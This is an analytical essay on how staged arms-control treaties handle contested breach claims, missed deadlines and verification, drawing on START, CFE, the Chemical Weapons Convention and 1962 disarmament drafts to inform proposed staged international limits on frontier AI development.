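# Breach claims in staged arms-control agreements and what they mean for staged limits on AI

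## Staged agreements and the problem of a contested breach

An arms-control agreement commits rival states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. Some of these agreements follow a staged schedule, an agreed series of cuts, limits or concessions, each due at a date or when a condition is met. For example, two states might each scrap a tenth of their missiles every year, or one might close a reactor and the other then lift an embargo. Recent papers on artificial intelligence use the same form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China move in stages to a halt on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, with the limit rising each time the parties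 meet a condition.

A later step in a staged agreement makes sense only if the other side took the earlier ones. So someone eventually has to decide what happens when one party accuses another of cheating, the accused denies it, and the next step is almost due.

### Why rivals disarm in steps

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), used an example about charity to explain the appeal of dividing an agreement into steps. Two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, whoever pays first can see that coming, and the deal may never start. If each gift is split, for illustration, into a hundred payments of $10,000, each party can test the other's good faith for $10,000 and never has more than one payment at risk. Cheating is also less attractive, because a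 party that keeps $10,000 now gives up all the payments still to come.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose two states, A and B, each have 1,000 missile launchers and agree to scrap 100 a year for five years, leaving each with 500. Each state undergoes a compliance review every year. If they had agreed to make the whole cut at once and B had scrapped nothing, A would have 500 launchers to B's 1,000. Under the staged schedule, A finds out at the first review, when it has 900 launchers to B's 1,000. B's failure to cut can put A at most 100 launchers behind between one review and the next, provided that the review catches the failure and B isn't secretly building new launchers.

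Staged cuts also give each side evidence of the other's compliance. Before A makes its third cut, it has seen B make two, and B has seen A do the same. This evidence matters more as the schedule goes on, because equal cuts take a larger share of the remaining force. A cut of 100 launchers is a tenth of each side's force in the first year and a sixth of what remains in the fifth.

Some experimental evidence supports starting small, though it fits arms control imperfectly. In *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), each member of a group chose every round whether to contribute a set amount to a joint project or nothing, and the project paid out only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced a high stake for all twelve rounds, some had six low-stake rounds and then a jump, and some saw the stake rise a little each round until it reached the high level in round seven. In the last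 round, 61.1% of the gradual groups succeeded, against 33.3% of those that faced the jump and 16.7% of those that began high. When participants were reshuffled into new groups, those from the gradual groups were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute than others, but they became less willing once their new partners failed to contribute.

That is a large effect, but nobody in this game could gain by cheating a partner who had contributed, so it tested players' confidence in one another and hardly tested their temptation to cheat. *One Step at a Time* cites an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which players twice faced a prisoners' dilemma (a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does). Starting small was the best arrangement there too, but cooperation stayed low in the high-stake round. The players in *One Step at a Time* also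 learned after every round whether the project had succeeded. The case for steps depends heavily on such shared knowledge, which states that hide things from one another often lack.

The schedule is also weak at its end. B complies in year two because it wants the benefits of years three, four and five. In year five it has no later stage to protect, unless the two states expect to want other agreements from each other later. Schelling thought many bargains hold for this reason, since the parties recognise that they would lose future deals if they broke trust.

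### The free exit and the honest party

Suppose A wants to stop, perhaps because a new government regrets the deal or a third state has begun to arm. If an accusation alone is enough to halt the schedule, A can accuse B of a breach, keep its remaining launchers, and blame B for the halt. In effect, the agreement binds A only for as long as A likes.

If the agreement takes that power away, A must keep cutting until B admits the breach or a body in which B has a veto confirms it. If B really is cheating, A scraps another 100 launchers every year while B scraps none, and the party that keeps to the agreement ends up weaker.

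The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, describes two camps of jurists on this dilemma. One camp saw no effective international means of making states keep their treaties, so it stressed the innocent party's need for a sanction of its own. The other feared that a state would allege a "trivial or even fictitious breach" to escape a treaty that had become embarrassing. The Commission noted that in many past cases the state denouncing a treaty had decided to end it for other reasons and alleged the violation mainly as a pretext. But it was also concerned about holding the innocent party to a treaty after a breach, and singled out disarmament treaties, where a state that has to keep observing the limits may be unable to protect itself while the violator arms.

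I doubt that an open right of withdrawal is enough to prevent invented breach claims, though it helps. A state that can leave lawfully has less need to invent a breach, and Finke argues that a signatory with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to violate the terms instead.

A state that wants to leave an agreement has reason to claim a breach even when the agreement allows withdrawal. Withdrawal clauses usually require a notice period, and a state that leaves without a grievance looks like the one that abandoned the agreement. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply where no party can switch off another's equipment, and a state that leaves as the injured party keeps its reputation.

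Most workable designs for staged agreements give an accusation of breach a limited effect for a limited time. How large that effect should be depends first on the alleged breach.

### Four grades of non-compliance

Imagine that A's satellites photograph 60 launchers at a depot where B's declarations show none. Several quite different stories fit that photograph.

B may have set the launchers aside for destruction and fallen behind because its scrapyard broke down. This is a late step, because both sides agree on what B owes and B still intends to deliver it. B may instead have removed the firing equipment and counted the launchers as eliminated, while A reads "eliminate" as "cut into pieces". This is a disputed reading, because the two sides agree on the facts but not on what the word means. A third possibility is that B's national total is correct, but an official listed the 60 launchers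 at the wrong base. This is a minor violation, because B has broken its duty to report locations but is still within its launcher limit. Finally, B may have deliberately left 60 working launchers undeclared so as to have them in a war. This would be a material breach, which treaty law defines as an unlawful repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

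These kinds of breach can be hard to tell apart. Ceylon objected in 1967, in a comment reprinted by AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization), that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material. A step still not taken three years after its deadline looks much like a refusal. Small violations can also add up to a large one, as when a party hides 12 launchers a year for five years and ends up with 60. A cheat may intend this. Schelling observed that if retaliation comes only in one large size, a party can proceed in increments and never commit the dramatic act that would trigger it.

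How serious a breach would be is a separate question from how certain it is that the breach happened. The U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses "violation" only for cases in which the government has reached a determination. It uses "compliance concern" where the government has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in enforcement, similarly distinguishes acts that only look suspicious, such as refusing one inspection, from truly uncooperative acts, the most serious of which is training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. An honest state may well refuse an inspection to protect its secrets, while a state that is cheating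 carefully may allow every inspection.

### Freeze, release and reversion

People speak of "suspending the schedule" as if that were a single act. It can mean at least three things.

In a freeze, all parties stay at the level they have reached, do not take the next step, and remain bound by the earlier limits. In a release, the limits no longer bind the accusing party, which may stop cutting its arsenal and may also build it up. In a reversion, the terms from before an earlier step apply again, so the parties are still limited, but less strictly.

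An agreement that merely allows "suspension" is risky because it does not specify whether suspension releases the parties from their limits or only freezes further cuts. Under the general rule in the International Law Commission's *Reports of the Commission to the General Assembly* (1966), suspension relieves the parties concerned of the obligation to perform the treaty towards each other, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This is closest to a release, and it applies to the accused as well as the accuser. The only limit is that they must refrain from acts that tend to make resumption impossible. A wronged party may suspend a treaty in part, so it could choose to withhold only its next cut, but drafters who want to guarantee a freeze need to specify it in the agreement.

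Suppose A and B have both made the cuts of years one and two, and each declares 800 launchers. In year three, before the third cut, A accuses B of hiding 60 launchers, which B denies. If A is right, B has 860. The table shows the position at the end of that year, assuming that B keeps any hidden launchers throughout and that neither side has built new ones yet. In this example, reversion restores the terms from before the second cut.

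| Response | Ceiling in force | A holds | B holds if the claim is false | B holds if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule continues | 700 | 700 | 700 | 760 |
| Freeze | 800 | 800 | 800 | 860 |
| Release | None for A | 800, free to build | 800 | 860 |
| Reversion | 900 | 800, may add 100 | 800, may add 100 | 860, may add 40 |

If A is right and the schedule continues, B keeps its margin of 60 launchers, but that margin grows from 7.5% of A's force at 800 launchers to 12% at 500. One more cut therefore weakens A's relative position only slightly, so long as B makes its own declared cut at the same time. If B stops cutting, A will have 700 launchers to B's 860. An honest party can probably wait safely through one step while somebody checks the facts, but waiting through three would be riskier.

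The freeze keeps A's position from getting worse, but it doesn't make B give up the 60. If A's claim is false, each state keeps 100 launchers it should have scrapped that year. This gives A no advantage over B, but it helps A if A only wants to stop cutting. If the freeze is never lifted, both states stay at 800 launchers instead of going down to 500, and A avoids the remaining cuts without penalty.

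Release protects an honest A best against a B that is racing ahead, because A can match whatever B builds. It also does the most harm if B is innocent. B would see A build without limit because of an accusation B knows to be false, and would be unlikely to keep to its own ceiling for long. The table shows no final figure for release because the agreement no longer sets one, and the outcome depends on how fast each side's factories work.

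Reversion has an odd result with launchers, even though it looks like the moderate choice. Restoring the old terms gives the parties a right to rebuild the launchers they scrapped, but it does not bring those launchers back. A would need to build 100 launchers to reach the restored ceiling of 900, while a cheating B would need 40. Worse, B's total of 860 is now below the ceiling, so reversion has made lawful the number that A complained about (though not the concealment). Reversion suits concessions that a state can take back quickly, such as a lifted embargo, much better than it suits destroyed hardware.

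All this assumes that each side's forces stay the same while the parties argue. That is roughly true of launchers, but it might not be true in a pause on AI. Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that as computing power grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

Whether A may respond by freezing, leaving or turning back is the last question to settle when drafting or judging such an agreement. The stages must be defined first, because nobody can call a cut late if the text gives no date, or call a launcher hidden if the text never required B to declare it. Someone must then establish the facts about the 60 launchers, and someone with the authority to do so must decide whether those facts amount to a breach, and of which grade. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides AI agreements in much the same way, into rules, technical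 means of verifying and enforcing them, and an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations.

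## How to write the stages and treat missed deadlines

The text can start the next stage on a fixed date or when a condition is met. With a date, A and B owe their third cut on 1 January of year three. With a condition, neither owes it until someone has certified the second cut. Dates are hard to dispute. For AI limits, Finke calls a fixed time limit trivially easy to verify and expects conditions that track the real danger to be harder. But with a date, each side still owes its next cut even if the other has broken its word, and a condition lets whoever certifies the cuts delay the next stage.

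### Stages that fall due by date

Three large disarmament treaties of the 1990s used dates to define their stages. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges its members to destroy all their chemical weapons.

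Article II of START I (US State Department, *START Treaty*) sets ceilings on what a party may still have. Article VIII of the CFE Treaty (text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1993) sets the share of its required cuts that a state must have made. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets shares, and the figures below are for its Category 1, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas.

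| Treaty | Deadline after entry into force | What each party owes by then |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 36 months | No more than 2,100 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 9,150 warheads |
| | 60 months | No more than 1,900 and 7,950 |
| | 84 months | No more than 1,600 and 6,000 |
| CFE | 16 months | At least 25% of required cuts, in each category |
| | 28 months | At least 60% |
| | 40 months | 100% |
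| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 years | At least 1% of Category 1 destroyed |
| | 5 years | At least 20% |
| | 7 years | At least 45% |
| | 10 years | 100% |

A requirement to destroy a share of a declared surplus is easier to verify than a ceiling, but a ceiling is closer to what A worries about because it also counts hidden weapons. Suppose B declares 1,000 launchers, hides another 60, and destroys 100 in front of inspectors. If the text asks for a share of the declared surplus, B has passed, because the inspectors saw the launchers destroyed. If the text sets a ceiling of 900, B is over it with 960, but the inspectors can find that out only by looking for launchers B never declared.

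The CFE shares depended on each state's own declaration. Within 30 days of entry into force, a state had to announce its "reduction liability", roughly the equipment it had declared minus the maximum it could keep. A state that declared too little equipment would therefore have to cut too little. But the shares applied to each of the five categories separately, so a state could not meet its 25 per cent by scrapping old guns and keeping every tank.

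START's interim ceilings apply by 36 and 60 months "and thereafter", so if the third phase had never happened, the second-phase ceilings would have kept binding both sides for as long as the treaty stayed in force. The CFE Treaty's numerical limits began only at month 40. A halt at month 30 would have left each state with 60 per cent of its surplus gone but no ceiling on what it held. A drafter who wants a stalled schedule to freeze the parties where they are should give every stage its own ceiling, with no end date.

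Much of START exists to prevent arguments over whether a party has met its limits. If a crew takes a missile out of its silo but leaves it at the base, the silo still counts as full. Up to a set number of bombers, each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counts as ten warheads and each Soviet one as eight, regardless of what it is carrying. A new silo counts once workers have finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging begins, whichever comes first. Both sides can work out the totals from the same evidence, although the totals don't describe either arsenal accurately. The CFE Treaty had similar rules for destroying weapons. A tank stopped counting once its owner had carried out one of the listed procedures and notified the other parties. A list like that would have settled whether B "eliminated" its launchers by removing the firing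 equipment.

The CFE schedule also set aside time to count equipment before large-scale destruction began. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 16-month first phase consisted of 120 days of baseline inspections followed by the first reduction year. During those 120 days, each state could destroy equipment at no more than two sites at once, presumably so that inspectors could check the initial figures against equipment that still existed.

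The reductions went well on the whole. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, reports that by the end of the second phase states had completed more than 70 per cent of all reductions, about 35,000 weapons, with Western countries generally ahead of Eastern ones. This overall figure doesn't prove that every state had reached 60 per cent in every category. But a state that is ten points ahead can lose a few months to a breakdown at a scrapyard and still meet the next deadline. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, long after the reduction period had ended.

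Dates are less helpful to a party that has been cheated. If B had missed START's 36-month ceiling, A would still have had to meet the 60-month deadline. A would have had to look outside the schedule, to the withdrawal clause or general treaty law, for permission to stop.

### Stages that open on a certificate

Governments drafted the opposite approach most fully in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed general and complete disarmament. States would have kept only the forces they needed to maintain internal order and contribute to a United Nations peace force. The American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on eight principles, which appear in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961).

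The fourth principle required a time limit for each stage, but the next stage could begin only after a review and "a decision that all such measures have been implemented and verified". Any new inspection arrangements for the next stage also had to be ready. The principle did not specify who would decide that the measures had been implemented and verified. The sixth principle gave inspectors access "without veto", but the two governments did not say whether anyone could veto the move to the next stage.

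McCloy and Zorin had also left open what inspectors could check. McCloy wanted them to confirm that the forces a state kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin would accept inspection of the weapons that states were destroying, but regarded inspection of the rest as espionage. This was again the difference between a ceiling and a share, and it meant that the two sides disagreed about what a certificate would confirm. According to a note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought Washington could accept the joint statement, but stressed that it was a statement of principles and not a disarmament plan.

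A United Nations record shows that the disarmament committee in Geneva considered two plans, a Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 and an American outline of 18 April.

In the American version, recorded in the United Nations' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962), Stage I would last three years. During the last three months, a Control Council, with the major powers as permanent members and other states in rotation, would review whether the parties had carried out all their Stage I undertakings, whether preparations for Stage II were complete, and whether all "militarily significant" states had joined. A permanent member that thought any of these conditions was unmet could have Stage I extended by up to three months. If it still objected, the question would go to a special session of the Security Council, and Stage II would begin only if the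 Security Council determined that all three conditions were met. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto that decision, so any one of them could have kept every party in Stage I.

In August 1962 the United States replaced this ending with a vote by the Control Council itself, which would need a two-thirds majority that included both the United States and the Soviet Union. Any permanent member could still obtain a delay of up to three months, after which the Control Council would vote again under the same rule. The change removed the individual vetoes of Britain, France and the government in Taipei, which then held China's seat on the Security Council. The two superpowers each kept a veto, and a little over a third of the Control Council could also block the move together.

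In the Soviet draft, by contrast, Stage I would begin six months after entry into force and last 15 months, or 18 under a September 1962 amendment. In the last three months of the stage, an International Disarmament Organization would review the results and report on them to the parties, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The transition article, Article 20, did not require anyone to approve the report and included no procedure for objections. The natural reading is that Stage II would start when the time for Stage I ran out.

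| | US outline, April 1962 | US amendment, August 1962 | Soviet draft, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews Stage I | Control Council | Control Council | International Disarmament Organization |
| Who certifies its end | Control Council; the Security Council if an objection persists | Two-thirds of the Control Council, including both superpowers | No one; the organization only reports |
| A major power objects | Up to three months' extension, then the Security Council | Up to three months' extension, then a second vote | No procedure |
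| No agreement after that | Stage II does not begin | Stage II does not begin | Stage II apparently begins on time |

What each side had to fear from the other's rule becomes clearer from what the drafts put into Stage I. The Soviet Stage I covered the means of delivering nuclear weapons, foreign bases and troops stationed abroad. Within 21 months of entry into force, the United States would have lost much of what it relied on to protect Western Europe. If it then suspected Moscow of hiding missiles, Article 20 gave it no way to hold back Stage II, in which it would have to destroy its nuclear weapons as well. (Another amendment of September 1962 let both powers keep some missiles until Stage II, which eased the problem a little.)

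Stage I of the American plan would have cut every major category of arms by 30 per cent and begun opening each country to inspection, zone by zone. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) leaves the first reductions in military bases to Stage II. A Soviet planner could imagine Washington collecting three years of inspection results and then voting against moving to Stage II, while it still had 70 per cent of its missiles and bombers and all its overseas bases.

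Moscow would have had the same vote, but a right to stop is worth more to whichever side is better off at the stopping point. The fifth McCloy-Zorin principle required that no state gain military advantage at any stage. This requirement matters in practice if a state can block the transition, because a side that is ahead can use its veto to keep its advantage, while neither side gains by halting between balanced stages.

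The American rule also made the schedule depend on states outside the treaty. The United States did not recognise the government in Beijing in 1962, but a country as large as China would very likely have counted as militarily significant, in which case Stage II could not have begun without it. China could have delayed everyone else's disarmament by not signing.

### Late without being in breach

Any deadline has to allow for breakdowns at the facilities that destroy weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most developed arrangements for such delays, and its members have had to use it.

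The Convention's order of destruction, as reproduced on acts.co.za, is based on a "principle of levelling out" and is meant to protect every member's security while destruction is under way. All holders must destroy the same percentages of their stockpiles by the same dates, so larger holders destroy more tonnes in each phase and the gap between large and small holders narrows. One holder's delay therefore affects the others, at least in principle, and the Convention does not let a late state extend its own deadline.

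A state that expected to miss the ten-year deadline had to apply to the Executive Council, the Convention's smaller governing body, by the end of year nine, with a proposed new date, an explanation of the delay and a detailed plan. The Council made a recommendation, and the Conference, in which every member has a vote, then decided on the request. The Conference could grant only the minimum extra time necessary, and no extension could run beyond fifteen years from entry into force. During the extension the state had to report on its progress at least every 90 days.

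To use this procedure, a state has to say in writing what weapons it still has and acknowledge that it must still destroy them. An honest state with technical problems loses little by doing so, but a state that is hiding weapons cannot ask for more time to destroy them without admitting that they exist. The application therefore helps distinguish a late step from concealment before the deadline passes and before anyone has made an accusation.

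The United States and Russia obtained extensions to 29 April 2012, the latest date the Convention allows, but they and Libya were going to miss it. In December 2011 the Conference voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, that the three should finish in the shortest time possible. Each had to submit a plan with a completion date and report regularly to the Council, and the Conference would review progress every year. The decision did not move the deadline or declare any of the three in breach, though some governments might have been content to call them violators. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline and eleven after the extended one.

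Patience worked here in favorable circumstances and might not work elsewhere. The late weapons were in declared depots under international inspection, the destruction plants kept running, and neither country was planning to fight with what remained. Patience would have been riskier with sixty launchers awaiting destruction while their crews were still training. The schedule also covered only what states had declared. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. The Conference was less lenient with Syria, whose voting rights it suspended in 2021 over chemical attacks and undeclared weapons.

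The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, goes further by letting a party report itself to the treaty's secretariat if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Another party or the secretariat may also raise the matter. A ten-member Implementation Committee then looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights.

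Russia tested this in 1995, when it announced that it could not end its use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the deadline of 1 January 1996. The parties tied international funding to regular progress reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objection. Foreign money paid for the closure of its factories, and Russia stopped producing the chemicals at the end of 2000. This was easier than an arms dispute because Russia wanted something the other parties could give or withhold, and because a few more years of production posed no military threat. But the order of events does carry over. The late party came forward first, then accepted tighter supervision in exchange for more time.

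### Size, order and reversibility

Secret production adds to what A can lose between one review and the next. If each step is *s* launchers, B can secretly build *p* launchers a month, and *t* months pass between reviews, then A can fall behind by up to

*s* + *p* × *t*

by the time of the next review. With annual cuts of 100 and secret production of ten a month, that comes to 100 + 120 = 220. If the parties cut 50 every six months instead, it falls to 50 + 60 = 110, even though the overall pace is the same. Smaller cuts alone would reduce only the first term. The second falls only if the reviews come more often, assuming that a review can detect hidden production in the first place.

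A drawback of smaller steps is that they add reviews, and each review is another chance to complain. If a party can claim a three-month delay at each review, five annual reviews allow up to 15 months of obstruction, and ten half-yearly reviews allow up to 30. It may be better to keep the reviews frequent but let a party claim only one delay a year.

Drafters often make the first cuts small and the last ones large. The CFE states had to make 25 per cent of their cuts in the first phase, 35 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. START's warhead ceiling dropped by 1,200 between the first and second phases and by 1,950 between the second and third, or 13 and 25 per cent of the previous ceiling. Starting small gives the parties time to learn to trust each other and the inspectors time to learn the job. It also leaves the largest cut for the last phase, where the schedule is weakest.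 One remedy is to withhold some benefit, such as the final part of a payment or the lifting of the last trade restriction, until inspectors have confirmed the last cut.

The order of steps should also reflect which steps a party can undo. In the American outline of 1962, as the United Nations text sets it out, each year of Stage I had two parts. In the first, states would move a third of the weapons due for elimination in that stage into depots under international supervision. In the second, they would destroy those weapons or convert them to peaceful use.

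The outline did not tie the depots to disputes, but a drafter could. Suppose A and B each have 800 launchers and have each moved 100 to a depot when A accuses B of a breach. The 200 launchers stay there while somebody checks the claim. If it is false, both sides destroy them, some weeks late. If it is true, A can take its 100 back. Under an ordinary freeze, a false accusation lets A keep 800 launchers in service. Here A is down to 700 whether it accuses B or not, so it gains much less from inventing a breach. The weakness is that A's depot is presumably on A's territory, where A could break the seals in an afternoon. The arrangement therefore works best for weapons that take a long time to make ready again.

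### What silence means, and how far one dispute spreads

Sooner or later a review body will fail to decide, perhaps because its members split or one doesn't attend. The agreement needs to specify a default outcome for such cases, or the parties will also argue about what happens next.

In both American versions of 1962, the default was to stop. The three-month limit applied only to extensions, so it did not prevent obstruction. Stage II still needed a positive decision, and an objecting power could delay it indefinitely by continuing to vote no. The transition clauses also did not specify what Stage I's limits would mean once Stage I had run past its three years. The Soviet default was to continue, which protects the schedule from a false accusation but leaves an honest party disarming while another cheats.

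A default that changes with time falls between these. For example, an objection could hold the next step for 90 days, after which the step would fall due unless the review body had voted to extend the hold. A could then delay its third cut by three months on its own word, but would need the review body's vote to delay it further. If A is right but loses the vote, it makes one more cut while the cheating party is 60 launchers over the limit. That is probably tolerable once but not four times, so the text should let A raise the objection again at the next stage with any new evidence it has.

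The right default also depends on whether each stage tightens or loosens the limits. Moving to the next stage by default adds restraint when the stages tighten the limits, but when they loosen them, as with a rising cap on AI training, it lets everyone do more of the dangerous activity because a committee is deadlocked. Some agreements combine a fixed date with a finding of compliance. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set one of its steps for a fixed date or for a clean finding by international inspectors, whichever came first, so a good record could bring the step forward but the lack of a finding could not delay it past that date.

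The last choice is how much of the agreement a single dispute can stop. Under the American outline, Stage II could not begin until the parties had carried out *all* Stage I undertakings. These covered missiles and tanks, but also observation posts at railway centres and annual reports on military spending. Under that wording, a dispute over a late spending report could have delayed the next cut in nuclear missiles.

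START has a neater way to handle one kind of dispute. If a party builds a missile with a front section of fundamentally new design, and the two sides cannot agree how many warheads to count for it, the matter goes to a joint commission. Until the commission agrees, the provisional count under the US State Department text is the largest number of warheads with which anyone has flight-tested that type. The parties can then argue for years while the rest of the treaty stays in effect. A provisional rule like this works well for disputes over how to read the treaty, because it only has to supply a number. It is much less useful for hidden launchers, where the parties disagree about what exists.

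Separating the items completely is also risky. If a dispute over launchers can delay only launcher cuts, B may comply fully on artillery, which it was going to scrap anyway, and cheat on the one category that would matter in a war. Drafters can reduce this risk by linking items that substitute for each other and separating those that don't. A serious claim about missile launchers would then delay the next cut in missiles and bombers, while tank cuts would go ahead on schedule.

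## How to establish the facts and limit false alarms

No one can judge how serious B's breach is until they know what A's satellites photographed at the depot. The 60 objects might be working launchers, transport trucks or training dummies.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Declarations are useful because they commit B to a claim that A can test, but they are not reliable evidence about hidden weapons. Once B has declared the depot empty, finding even one launcher there proves the declaration wrong, although it doesn't prove that B lied.

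National technical means, a state's own monitoring tools such as satellites and signals collection, need no permission from B. They work best on large objects that take a long time to build. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the great powers limited battleships between the world wars without inspections, because spies could watch the ships take shape over several years. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) notes that the SALT agreements on long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also relied on each side's own intelligence. Small, mobile objects are harder to monitor this way. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that travelled on mobile launchers, often out of sight of satellites, and the United States wanted inspectors on the ground as well.

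In a routine inspection, inspectors visit declared sites, count what is there and watch weapons being destroyed. A learns a lot about those sites and very little about anywhere else. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, can cover other places. If inspectors reach the depot within a day, B will struggle to move 60 launchers first, but if they arrive after a month, B has had time to move them and an empty depot proves almost nothing.

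Continuous monitoring uses instruments or resident inspectors at a fixed point, such as a factory gate. It is the best check on new production, as long as B has no second factory.

Informants can report orders and intentions, which cameras cannot record. For years after the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman write that this came to light when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But A cannot count on such a defection from B's government, and a defector may exaggerate to make himself valuable.

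### Monitoring that gives too much away

B could remove most of A's doubts by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States rarely offer this, and Coe and Vaynman think states have good reason not to, since an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to catch cheating often enough to deter B from cheating, without exposing so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement.

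Coe and Vaynman put this into a model. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, B will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is what B gains by being newly armed, and k is the cost of the build-up. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 7, so monitoring has to catch at least 62.5% of the build-ups that have not yet succeeded. If G rises to 45, it has to catch at least 75%.

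That is the minimum, but there is also a maximum, because the access that raises τ also improves A's prospects in a war. If the maximum is lower than the minimum, no inspection arrangement will work and the two states will keep arming.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

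Careful design can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF missiles, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The two sides later settled on narrower access. At a missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the arrangement would catch enough.

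A satellite that counts launchers more accurately also provides more accurate targets, so better sensors don't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) develops this point for small satellites and AI, and an essay in War on the Rocks applies the same trade-off to verifying AI agreements.

### Consultative commissions and secret evidence

A may be able to clear up the 60 launchers by asking B about them. Many arms-control treaties set up a consultative commission for this purpose. Delegates meet in private, where one side raises a concern and the other explains. They can also agree on new procedures, for example that B will park its training dummies in the open with their covers off.

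The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission worked this way. It had no inspectors of its own and could not rule against either government. Such a commission is useful when the accused has an innocent explanation and wants to give it. A guilty party can use the meetings to delay, so the agreement should set a deadline for B's answer and let A ask for an inspection if the answer is unconvincing.

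A also has to decide how much to reveal. Suppose it learned about the launchers from an officer in B's army. If A shows the commission his report, B may be able to identify him. Coe and Vaynman compare this with a "disclosure dilemma" described by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in which a state that discloses another's cheating may weaken other states' incentives to comply, or its own ability to detect cheating later. But if A keeps the report secret, B can deny everything, and other governments have to take A's word for it. The United States faced versions of this problem over Russia's 9M729 missile and North Korea's uranium enrichment.

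One solution is for A to use the secret report only to decide where to look. It can request inspections of four depots, including the one the officer named, and then rely on what the inspectors find. It can also rely on commercial satellite images. A trusted third party could instead examine the evidence and report only its conclusion, but B would have to believe that A's spies had not infiltrated it, which would be difficult after Iraq.

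### How often an alarm is false

Suppose there is a 10% chance that B is cheating. A's monitoring detects 80% of cheating, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews where the other party has complied. In 1,000 such reviews, 100 would involve cheating, and 80 of those would produce an alarm. The other 900 would involve a compliant party, and 45 of those would produce a false alarm. Of the 125 alarms, 80 would be correct, so an alarm would mean a 64% chance that B is cheating. If A made an accusation after every alarm, more than a third of its accusations would be false.

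False alarms also accumulate. A and B each undergo five annual reviews, ten in total. If both are honest throughout, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An agreement that stops at the first alarm could therefore easily stop without any breach.

A could wait until two sources, say a satellite and an informant, both indicate a breach. Suppose each has the same error rates as before. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm about an honest party in only 0.25% of reviews (5% of 5%). An alarm is then about 97% likely to be correct, and the chance of a false alarm over ten reviews falls to about 2.5%. But the two sources will both detect a real cheat only 64% of the time.

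| Rule for raising an alarm | Detects a cheat | False alarm per review | Alarm is correct | At least one false alarm in ten honest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 5% | 64% | 40% |
| Either of two independent sources | 96% | 9.75% | 52% | 64% |
| Both of two independent sources | 64% | 0.25% | 97% | 2.5% |
| Both sources, half of false alarms shared | 64% | 2.5% | 74% | 22% |

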